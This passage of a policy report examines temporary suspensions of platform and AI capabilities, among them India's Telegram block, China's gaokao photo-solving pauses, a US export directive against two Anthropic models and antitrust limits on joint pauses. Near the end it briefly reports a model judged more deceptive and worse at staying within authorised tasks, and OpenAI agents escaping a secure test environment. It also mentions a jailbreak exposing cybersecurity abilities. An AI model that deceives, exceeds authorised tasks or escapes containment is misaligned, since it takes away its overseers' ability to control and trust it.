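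At the hearing on 18 June, Karia seemed troubled by the scale of the block and asked, "Can you block someone else's right to protect somebody else?" The Wire's *Delhi HC Upholds Telegram Ban* (2026) reported both the question and the next day's ruling, in which Karia sided with the government on every point. Karia held that the government can block a whole app under Section 69A and that the order was not disproportionate. The judgment found the block necessary because removing channels had failed, and narrowly tailored because the ministry had set fixed end dates.

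The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, objected to both measures. Like Telegram, it argued that Section 69A does not allow the government to shut down a platform that many people use lawfully, according to CADE's *Internet Freedom Foundation criticises India’s Telegram block over NEET exam fraud concerns* (2026). In a statement quoted by South First (2026), it also said that leaks begin with insiders and in the printing and delivery of exam papers, so blocking Telegram distracts from the real failure. It asked the ministry to withdraw the editing ban or state its legal basis.

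The IFF's point about insiders is a good argument against relying on the block to stop leaks. It is a weaker argument against the actual order, because fraudsters can sell fake exam papers without an insider's help.

Nishith Desai Associates' reading of the law is more persuasive. The firm notes that the Act's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and that people send information through Telegram but do not send Telegram itself. But it also reports that the Supreme Court in *Anuradha Bhasin* understood Section 69A to permit blocking whole websites, though not the whole internet. If a website can be blocked, extending the power to an app is a smaller step than the critics suggest.

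The editing ban is harder to fit within the section. Karia explained why edited messages could cause public disorder and found the ban's duration acceptable, but the finding on legal power covered only "blocking public access to Telegram". The judgment contains no separate analysis of whether a power to block information lets the ministry order a company to disable part of its product. The legal basis for suspending the feature is therefore less certain, even though this was by far the less disruptive measure.

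The finding on proportionality is the weakest part of the ruling. The block's short duration reduces its harm but does not show that a narrower measure would have failed. Nishith Desai Associates lists several narrower measures that the judgment does not examine, such as hiding exam-related channels from search, stopping identified operators from creating new public channels and freezing the bank accounts that collected payments. Sinha (2026), in *India's Telegram Ban Risks Normalizing Platform-Wide Blocking*, also argues that the court accepted the government's account of the alternatives with very little scrutiny.

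The government's best defense is that it had run out of time, though its own delay was partly to blame. When it issued the order, the retest was five days away, and some of the alternatives would have needed new work by Telegram or slow police investigations. But the NTA had reported the problem on 21 May, and the ministry didn't call a meeting until 1 June.

Critics also argue that VPNs made the block pointless, since professional fraudsters are the people most likely to use them. But sellers need buyers, so a block that kept most candidates off Telegram would have hurt the business even if every seller evaded it, unless buyers and sellers found each other elsewhere. Durov said that leaks had "just moved to other apps", according to Open Magazine's *‘Punishes 150M Users’* (2026). Republic World's *Social Media Posts Fake, Question Papers Safe* (2026) reported that on 19 June, with Telegram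 blocked, the NTA was denying a surge of leak claims on social media. This shows that rumours continued, but not how many candidates paid for a fake paper.

### Whether fraud fell

No agency or researcher appears to have measured the effect of either suspension on fraud. By 23 June the authorities had reported no major instances of fraud linked to the retest, according to ThePrint. This is weak evidence that the block worked, because the NTA said it held the retest under comprehensive security and surveillance, which could have produced the same result with Telegram running normally.

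Claims of a leak continued. On 22 June the NTA denied a claim, made in a video, that the paper had appeared on Telegram before the exam, according to News On AIR's *NTA refutes claims of NEET UG 2026 Re-Examination question paper leak* (2026). Kumari (2026), in *NEET UG 2026*, reported another denial on 27 June, when the editing ban was still in force. The NTA called the material fake both times. The claims show that disabling one method of fabricating a leak was not enough to end the accusations. They do not show that Telegram ignored the ban, because neither report establishes that anyone had edited an old message, and a forger can make a misleading video without editing messages.

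A useful test would compare fraud complaints, and payments to known fraudulent accounts, before, during and after the block, and would include fraud on other apps. Police and banks probably hold much of that information. VPN download figures can't replace it, because someone who installed a VPN that week may have wanted to find a fake exam paper, join a study group or talk to a relative.

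## China's suspension of AI photo-solving during the gaokao

In China, several competing AI companies restricted photo-solving during the same gaokao exam hours in June 2025 and again in June 2026. This is the closest known case to a joint, temporary suspension of an AI capability. India's IT ministry, by comparison, told a single company to switch off one function.

The gaokao is often the only way for Chinese school-leavers to impress university admissions officials, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025). About 13.4 million people took it in 2025, and 12.9 million registered for it in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). The nationwide exams are on 7 and 8 June, and some provinces hold further exams until 10 June.

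Chinese pupils had photo-solving apps long before chatbots. The first appeared as early as 2013, and one company, Zuoyebang, built a bank of 300 million questions, according to Sixth Tone's *China blocks apps helping students with their homework*. Such an app can only find questions already in its database, so an AI model that can work through a question it has never seen is a much bigger threat to an exam whose questions are new.

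### How each company refused photos

The companies restricted different features. Moonshot's chatbot Kimi refused any uploaded image in newspaper tests from June 2025, which City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) summarises. ByteDance's Doubao could still identify a landscape but rejected photos of exam questions. Alibaba's Qwen, tested through its Tongyi app, also read ordinary pictures and displayed a message that photo-solving was temporarily closed. Quark, another Alibaba app, shut its question-answering service but kept general image recognition.

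Ding wrote that Tencent's Yuanbao suspended photo recognition altogether during exam hours, but Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) describes it as refusing photos of test papers, so the block may have been narrower than Kimi's. DeepSeek told users that its features were unavailable during certain hours, according to TechSpot, and at least one user complained that they couldn't upload pictures to it.

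The table shows what each design had to recognise and the mistakes this leads to. The last two columns are inferences from how the apps behaved, because the companies have not described their filters.

| Product | Behaviour in exam hours, June 2025 | What the software has to recognise | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Refused every image | That the upload is an image | Refuses all legitimate image use |
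| Yuanbao | Suspended photo recognition | That the user wants an image read | Much the same as Kimi, if the block covered all photos |
| Doubao | Read ordinary photos, rejected exam questions | That the picture shows an exam question | Refuses homework and mock papers; may miss a disguised question |
| Qwen | Read ordinary photos, refused to solve test papers | That the picture shows an exam question | Same as Doubao |
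| Quark | Closed question answering, kept image recognition | That the user wants an answer, rather than a description | Refuses harmless questions; may still read out an exam question |

Kimi's design is the crudest and the hardest to get around. It blocks pictures without checking what they show, so a candidate gains nothing by cropping a picture or taking it at an angle. But it also blocks people who want to use the function for something else, such as translating a menu.

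Doubao and Qwen spare that user, but filtering is much harder for them because the companies don't have the exam paper, which stays secret until the session starts. A filter therefore has to look for features that exam questions share, such as numbered items or a geometry diagram with a line of text beneath it, and a 14-year-old's homework has them too. TechSpot reported that Doubao still refused when told the question had nothing to do with an exam. That is sensible, since a cheat would say the same thing, but it leaves an honest user with no way to get past the refusal.

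The authorities could in principle make such a filter far more precise by giving the companies the exam questions as each session began. The software could then block uploads that matched the paper and let homework through. But the education ministry would have to share the paper with several companies while candidates were still writing. No account of either year mentions such an arrangement.

For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, reporters 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested that year's controls outside an exam site in Shenzhen. At 8:30 on 7 June, before the first paper began, they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock gaokao paper from two phones. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, it replied only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same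 screenshot.

This is good evidence that four competing products had restrictions in force on the same morning. It also shows that the filters wrongly blocked legitimate revision material, in this case a mock paper, as expected. A user who read the message on the Huawei phone would not know that there was an exam-related suspension, or that trying again that evening might work.

Accounts differ on how far the 2026 restrictions went. Two commentaries on the state news portal China.org.cn reported that the companies had also switched off essay generation. But *大厂AI，激战高考* (王, 2026) found that typed conversation was unaffected and that users could still get scenery and food identified. The first gaokao paper is Chinese, which includes an essay, so it matters whether typing in an essay title would have produced an answer. None of the three articles describes anyone trying it.

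The suspension was very short for any one user. TechSpot reported that the gaokao involved nine hours of exams over three days, and Doubao's operator promised to restore photo-solving between sessions. By comparison, India's ban on message editing lasted two weeks.

### Whether the government ordered it

Nobody appears to have published an order telling AI companies to suspend photo-solving in either year, so the best evidence of what the Chinese government wanted comes from general exam-security instructions and the companies' remarks. By contrast, Iraq's communications ministry announces its internet cuts, and India's confidential order against Telegram became public in court.

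On 13 January 2026 the education ministry (教育部) issued its annual notice on university admissions. It called for a campaign to clean up the exam-related online environment and for action against phone cheating and sales of cheating equipment. The notice names no AI platform. It is addressed to provincial admissions committees, education departments and universities, so it gives AI companies no instructions.

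The ministry then held a video conference on exam security on 21 April. *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination* (Zou, 2026) reports that the official summary called for preventing high-tech cheating. China's internet regulator and police ministry also took part, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). The planning therefore included officials who could have spoken to AI companies, but neither article reports that they did.

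On 26 May, after rumours of a ban spread online, the Chinese outlet Red Star News asked several companies what they planned to do. A Doubao customer service agent said that photo-solving would be disabled but that no notice had arrived yet. Baidu said it had received no notice about restricting its Wenxin model. An employee of the AI company iFlytek had no definite information but expected every large model to have some limits. Tencent's representative pointed out that Yuanbao had refused to answer exam questions the year before.

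These replies are weaker evidence of independence than they first appear. City News Service wrote that Baidu had received no "directives", which suggests the government. The Chinese wording in 中国日报's *“高考期间AI工具将禁用”?* (2026), a bilingual article from China Daily, is *tongzhi*, an ordinary word for a notice. Doubao's agent may simply have been waiting for an announcement from ByteDance's own managers. The exam was also still 12 days away. (City News Service dates it to 7–9 July, which is a mistake for June.)

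By 29 May the main AI platforms were all giving the same answer. They told the state broadcaster CCTV that they would stay available but apply special controls to exam-related functions, Asia Business Daily reported. The controls would follow the exam timetable, and homework-help services for schoolchildren would also restrict question answering. The companies may have received an instruction in those three days, or CCTV may have reached better-informed staff, or the companies may have been more careful in answering a state broadcaster.

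The most direct hint of an order came in June 2025, when Doubao told a user that it was suspending question answering "according to relevant requirements", as TechSpot reported. The message did not identify who had set the requirements. Mothership, citing the Guardian, reported that none of the companies had made an official statement. The public learned about the restrictions mainly from university students who ran into them.

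Chinese commentators still described the arrangement differently after the 2026 exam. In *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (2026), Xing Yanru called it self-discipline by the technology industry. In *当高考遇见AI* (2026), Xing Wei, a researcher at an institute of the state planning agency, wrote that the platforms had taken the initiative in carrying out "control requirements". Xing Wei also called the shutdown a consensus among education authorities, technology platforms and society, and suggested using the approach in other high-risk settings.

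*科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), a commentary from a Shandong broadcaster, has the same ambiguity. It calls the suspension an industry consensus, but also cites an earlier document in which the education ministry and four other departments demanded precautions against cheating with AI. That document may be the "AI + Education" action plan of April 2026, which requires AI applications to be safe, trustworthy and controllable, according to *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026). A general duty to prevent cheating would put pressure on a company, but it wouldn't specify which function to close or when.

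The companies may not have needed a detailed order, because regulators had already shown that they disapproved of photo-solving. In 2021 the education ministry ruled that photo-search apps for schoolchildren could operate only with its approval, on the grounds that pupils were using them to avoid thinking. *Chinese regulators suspend homework answer search apps* (Lee, 2021) reports that two such services, Tipaipai and Afanti, had already said that August that they would drop the feature. An AI company would therefore have known that offering the same function to candidates during the gaokao was risky.

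The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance compete to help families prepare for the exam and choose universities afterwards, and 王 calls choosing universities the main battleground. Baidu's admissions assistant had more than 10 million users on 25 June 2025 alone, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. Switching off one function for a few hours probably costs a company very little, while a cheating scandal involving its app could lose it families' trust just before the most valuable weeks of the season.

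Officials most likely made their expectations clear, perhaps privately, and the companies found it easy to comply. Doubao's reference to requirements and the uniform replies to CCTV fit this explanation better than an agreement among the companies alone. However, the evidence would look much the same if each company had acted independently for fear of the regulator. The gaokao shows that competitors can suspend a capability at the same time, but it is poor evidence about compulsion because no company is known to have refused and the consequences of refusing are unknown.

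### Legitimate users who lost the function

In June 2025, university students who weren't taking the gaokao complained that they could not use AI tools they relied on for their work. The apps would not process their photos. In 2026, homework services joined the restrictions, which affected schoolchildren too.

Even candidates have legitimate uses for photo-solving. Xinhua interviewed a student in Tianjin who photographs questions she got wrong, has an AI tool explain her mistakes and asks it for similar questions to practise. She could do this in the evenings during the gaokao if the companies restored the function on time.

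A filter will almost always refuse more honest users than cheats, because cheating is rare and photo uploads are common. As an invented example, suppose users upload 50 million images during exam hours and 5,000 of them come from people cheating. A filter that catches 95% of the cheating and wrongly refuses 2% of everything else would stop 4,750 cheating requests and about one million legitimate ones, so fewer than one in 200 refusals would involve cheating.

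The next table varies the example. All of its numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Cheating requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate refusals per cheating request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 2% wrong refusals | 4,750 | 999,900 | About 210 |
| Filter with 0.1% wrong refusals | 4,750 | 49,995 | About 11 |
| Refusing every image, as Kimi did | 5,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 |
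| Filter with 2% wrong refusals, but only 50 cheating requests | About 48 | About 1 million | About 21,000 |

Refusing every image instead of using the first filter would stop 250 more cheating requests but would also block another 49 million legitimate ones. That is hard to justify unless a company has no reliable filter. The last row matters most for the gaokao. If security in the exam halls already stops nearly all cheating, the filter would catch very few cheaters but still refuse just as many honest users.

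A flat 2% error rate is also too low an estimate for a filter like Doubao's, because its mistakes would fall mostly on students. If one upload in ten is homework and the filter can't tell homework from an exam paper, it would refuse nearly five million legitimate requests, while people photographing plants or menus would be unaffected.

A million wrong refusals may still be acceptable. Most of those users lose one function for a few hours, whereas a successful cheat can take a university place from someone else. But the trade-off is hard to judge because no company has published how many requests it refused in either year, and no authority has estimated how much cheating the refusals prevented.

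The companies could estimate attempted cheating well if they kept the refused images. Once the exam questions were public, they could search them for photos of the real paper uploaded while candidates were still in the hall. Almost every match would indicate a security breach, and the remaining refusals would give a rough count of the honest users affected. Keeping millions of people's photos would raise privacy problems, though a company could delete everything that didn't match.

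### How much cheating was left to stop

The main argument against the suspension is that candidates couldn't use a chatbot anyway. Phones, smart watches and smart glasses are banned from exam rooms, and the education ministry treats bringing one in as cheating even if it is switched off, Shan reported. Authorities also jam signals. Several provinces tightened checks for smart glasses in 2026, according to Global Times' *Multiple regions update gaokao security rules* (2026). When CCTV reported the AI restrictions, some Chinese internet users asked what the restrictions could add to security this strict.

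In *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), an essay that Nanyang Technological University republished, Singapore education researchers Looi Chee Kit and Wong Lung Hsiang described the suspension as voluntary and as more of a "performative signal" than a way of closing real loopholes. In their view, it showed students that someone was watching and reminded platforms that they were not above regulation.

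But the halls are not perfectly secure. On 7 June 2021 a candidate in Hubei province got a phone past the security check by hiding it in a thin piece of clothing and raising both hands. Forty-six minutes into the maths paper, the candidate photographed some questions and uploaded them to Xiaoyuan Souti, a photo-search app. According to 21英语网, a Chinese news site for learners of English, a local official suggested the jamming equipment had failed to block the phone's 5G signal.

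The upload produced no answer. The app's owner said that its staff had spotted a suspected gaokao question while monitoring the system, withheld any results and reported the user after the exam. This is the company's own account, and the app might have had nothing to show anyway, since a new exam question was unlikely to be in its database. The phone ban, the security check and the jamming had all failed that afternoon, which left the provider as the last barrier. A modern chatbot without restrictions would probably have solved the problem.

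Xie Yongjiang, a scholar of internet law in Beijing, defends the suspension on these grounds, telling Shan that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole "infinitely". AI does remove the need for a skilled accomplice, but "infinitely" is an exaggeration, because one smuggled phone helps only the few people who can see it or receive its messages.

The suspension does much less to stop a candidate who has a helper outside the hall. The helper can receive the photo through an ordinary messaging app and type the question into a chatbot, because the suspension left typed conversation available. Users can also switch to foreign services. In 2025 one user of Weibo, a Chinese social network, cursed the gaokao candidates because DeepSeek would no longer accept pictures, and wrote, "I have to download ChatGPT again". That user was probably trying to do coursework, so the post is evidence of a bystander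 switching services, not of cheating, but a cheat's helper could switch just as easily.

The suspension most hinders a candidate working alone with a hidden phone, who would have to type each question without an invigilator noticing. Typing out a geometry problem with a diagram could take longer than the exam allows.

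## Who can order an AI suspension, and whether companies comply

Telecom operators are better evidence about compulsion than China's AI companies, because governments openly order operators to cut service and regulators have punished some operators in other disputes.

### What a telecom operator risks by refusing

The news outlet Baghdad Today obtained a letter in which an Iraqi ministry announced an exam shutdown to the country's three mobile operators, Asiacell, Zain Iraq and Korek. In the passage quoted by the Internet Society, the ministry cited "directives issued by the higher authorities" and said internet service would stop from 6:00 to 8:00, but mentioned no law or penalty.

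The operators already know the penalty. Each holds a 15-year licence worth $1.25 billion and owes the state 18% of its revenue, according to Shafaq News' *Telecom debts cover half of Iraq’s salaries, MP says* (2025). Telecom licences and laws commonly require operators to suspend service on government orders. In India, for example, the Telecommunications Act of 2023 gives the government this power in a public emergency, and the rules under it limit each order to 15 days.

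Korek has learned what losing the regulator's favour means. In February 2025 Iraq's Communications and Media Commission ordered the companies that link Korek to the wider internet to cut it off, citing unpaid debts and "continued violations", according to the Internet Society. When the regulator announced a suspension, it also told Korek to compensate its subscribers under the terms of its expired licence, as Shafaq News' *Korek Telecom calls internet cutoff “Unprecedented and Arbitrary”* reported. Korek protested that the regulator was violating Iraqis' fundamental rights. (Shafaq's article on telecom debts puts a cut-off in October 2025, so there may have been more than one.)

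The regulator could punish Korek without its cooperation, because other companies controlled its connection. Korek was also a fairly low-risk target, with roughly 3% of Iraq's internet users. Cutting off Asiacell or Zain would probably anger far more people, so the same threat may be less believable against them, although they also have more to lose.

Fines seem to matter much less to operators than their licences. In a dispute over licence conditions that began in 2008, Iraq fined Zain $9 million and Asiacell $300,000, according to MEED, a business magazine covering the Middle East. Zain's fine was less than 1% of the value of its current licence. An operator could pay a fine that small and carry on, but it can't run a mobile network without a licence.

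Foreign ownership doesn't protect an operator from shutdown orders either. Foreign Arab companies hold majority stakes in all three carriers, and the communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, complained in May 2026 that Iraq therefore lacks "national sovereignty" over its telecoms. Shafaq News' *Communications Minister vows to revive stalled 5G operator in Iraq* (2026) reports that Sanad wants a state-owned competitor. The carriers still take part in exam shutdowns because their towers, staff and customers are in Iraq.

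Operators don't have to agree with the aim of a shutdown order to comply with it. One that worries about its reputation can obey and still shift the blame to the government, as MTN did in Sudan when it told customers that the cabinet had directed the cuts.

### Legal powers over AI providers

Few governments have as much control over AI companies. The European Commission has some of the clearest written powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

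Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and test a model. It can then request that the provider reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This procedure suits a model with a lasting defect, but it would be a slow way to switch off one capability at a set time the next day.

China's supervision of AI companies is closer to telecom licensing. Its interim rules on generative AI services offered to the public took effect in August 2023. They require providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, regulators can order it to suspend the service. A Chinese AI company therefore has good reason to restrict its service during the gaokao even if regulators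 only hint that it should.

US federal law has no obvious equivalent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

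In practice, the government may have more control than the order suggests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by the news site Axios. VandeHei does not name the models or the legal authority, so it is unclear whether any company could have refused.

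Older emergency laws are poorly suited to suspending an AI capability. The Communications Act allows the president to close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war, but Congress wrote that power for networks, not for one function of a chatbot. State law also provides little authority for a suspension. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can sue those that don't. As enacted, it does not let officials order a model offline.

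### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law instead. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

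Anthropic had to go further than the directive because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Amazon, whose cloud service also gave customers access to the models, announced late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. The whole suspension was under way within hours.

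Anthropic complied but argued that the order was a mistake. It understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that exposed Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

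This case is unusually good evidence about the effect of compulsion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company then obeyed a formal directive about the same model on the day it arrived. Export control law carries heavy penalties, and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to avoid a long fight. Bove writes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the company's federal contracts and planned stock market listing.

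Anthropic obeyed even though the directive's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown reports that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

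Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called this use of export law unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Access to the models was restored before these doubts could make much difference. On 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted and that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

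A company facing such an order will usually find it safer to comply first and argue later. Telegram did much the same in India, where it challenged the ministry's directions but told the court it had followed them.

Export control law is still a clumsy way to suspend a capability. It regulates who may receive something, but the government was worried about what the model could do. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship reliably, Americans could have kept using the cybersecurity functions that prompted the order. The directive also set no end date, so customers could not plan around it the way Iraqis can plan around shutdowns that follow an exam timetable.

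Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department regularly sends companies private letters of this sort, mainly about semiconductor exports to China. It warns that, without broader safety rules for AI, one-off private directives may be the department's only option. These directives are quick, but the public cannot read them, and rival companies cannot tell whether they face the same rule.

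On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. The developer was probably more willing to comply two weeks after the Anthropic directive than it would have been in May. Anthropic promised to give federal officials early access to future models.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and Grok in Southeast Asia

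Governments have less control over a foreign provider, but they can still restrict its service through app stores and networks. In February 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend its app while the company brought its handling of personal data into line with Korean law. DeepSeek accepted, and the app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on 15 February. It returned on 28 April, after the company revised its privacy policy.

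DeepSeek gave up little by agreeing. The suspension stopped new downloads, which was enough to give the company a reason to negotiate, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone. DeepSeek's model therefore remained available in South Korea throughout, and a government trying to suspend a capability would need to do much more.

Indonesia and Malaysia were stricter with Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In early January 2026, users were using it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. Malaysia's regulator had sent X two formal notices and found the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse.

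On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. Grok would also refuse to generate such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after assurances from X.

The blocks therefore ended with the provider changing one function, which a network operator could not have done. The change can't be attributed to the blocks alone, because Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations in the same week. X's announcement also overstated the result, since Guardian reporters could still make such material with the separate Grok app afterwards. A regulator that lifts a block based on a company's promise needs to test the function itself.

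In both episodes, the government used a temporary loss of access to get a lasting change. An exam-style suspension would require less of the provider, which could restore everything afterwards, but it would leave no time to negotiate. DeepSeek took about ten weeks to satisfy the Korean regulator, and X took days to make a change under pressure from several countries.

### The request to pause cryptography research

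In December 2026, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The NSA, which both breaks codes and protects government communications, wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. This account relies on a summary of the Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

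While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had not broken the encryption in common use, but VandeHei reports that they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

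OpenAI restricted at least some of the research. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November and quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The date of the NSA's request is too vague to tell whether it came before Chen's instruction, so OpenAI may have been responding to the agency or acting on its own.

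Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

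One part of the statement describes something close to an AI capability suspension. The two rival companies were both strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unlike a temporary suspension, these restrictions had no end date.

This should not count as a refusal. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' statement doesn't mention a request. They may have paused some projects and continued others, or moved the work to a small team, as the agency reportedly wanted.

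Unlike in most of the other cases, outsiders can't check whether a lab has suspended internal research. Cloudflare can see within minutes whether Iraqi traffic has fallen, and a reporter in Shenzhen can send a chatbot a mock exam question, but nobody outside a lab can see which problems its researchers are giving to an unreleased model. A government would need inspectors or access to the company's records to verify the suspension, whereas public tests may be enough for a consumer product.

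### A model OpenAI held back itself

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

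This shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss when it agrees with the aim. But the decision was easier than withdrawing a product in use, because no customer lost anything they already had, and OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and chose when to try again. Anthropic declined when officials asked it to withdraw Fable, a model it had already released and considered safe. Agreement is therefore a weak basis for a suspension that several companies have to start at the same hour, because a company that disagrees about the danger can carry on.

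### Why rivals can't simply agree to suspend

A company that suspends a capability while its rivals keep theirs may lose customers and achieve little, since users can switch to a rival. An agreement to suspend together would solve this problem, but agreements between competitors to restrict what they offer are highly suspect under US antitrust law.

On 18 September 2026, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to slow AI development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged agreement took shape mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported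 it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

The subscribers argue that they will get less for their money if rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. As evidence that coordination had already begun, they cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies' supporters could read the same sentence as the best argument for coordination.

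An antitrust case would require proof that the companies made an agreement. Public praise for the same idea from four executives is weaker evidence than a private promise to delay particular products. An agreement would be much easier to prove if the suspension had a shared start time and a named capability, because the companies would have had to settle those details with each other.

A good motive might not make such an arrangement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that a short pause of one dangerous function differs from a ban on price competition, but they would be taking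 a legal risk.

The lawsuit's plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, Huamani reports. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. By the plaintiffs' reasoning, OpenAI was free to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause training for a second time in late September. Fortune reported that pause after OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

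Amodei had foreseen the difficulty. In the essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, and sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

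Altman is probably right about much of the everyday work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Amodei's caution makes more sense for a joint suspension, which, unlike exchanging warnings about an attack, takes a product away from customers.

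A binding government order changes the companies' antitrust position because each company is obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such deals, applies only where there is an agreement. Officials could send every provider the same instruction with the same hours, and the companies would not need to discuss whether to comply. They would still have to avoid using the order as cover for agreeing on anything else, such as a later restart.

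An informal request gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit official approval would not have made the scheme legal. If two AI companies agreed with each other to halt a product because an agency had privately encouraged them, a court could reject that defense too.

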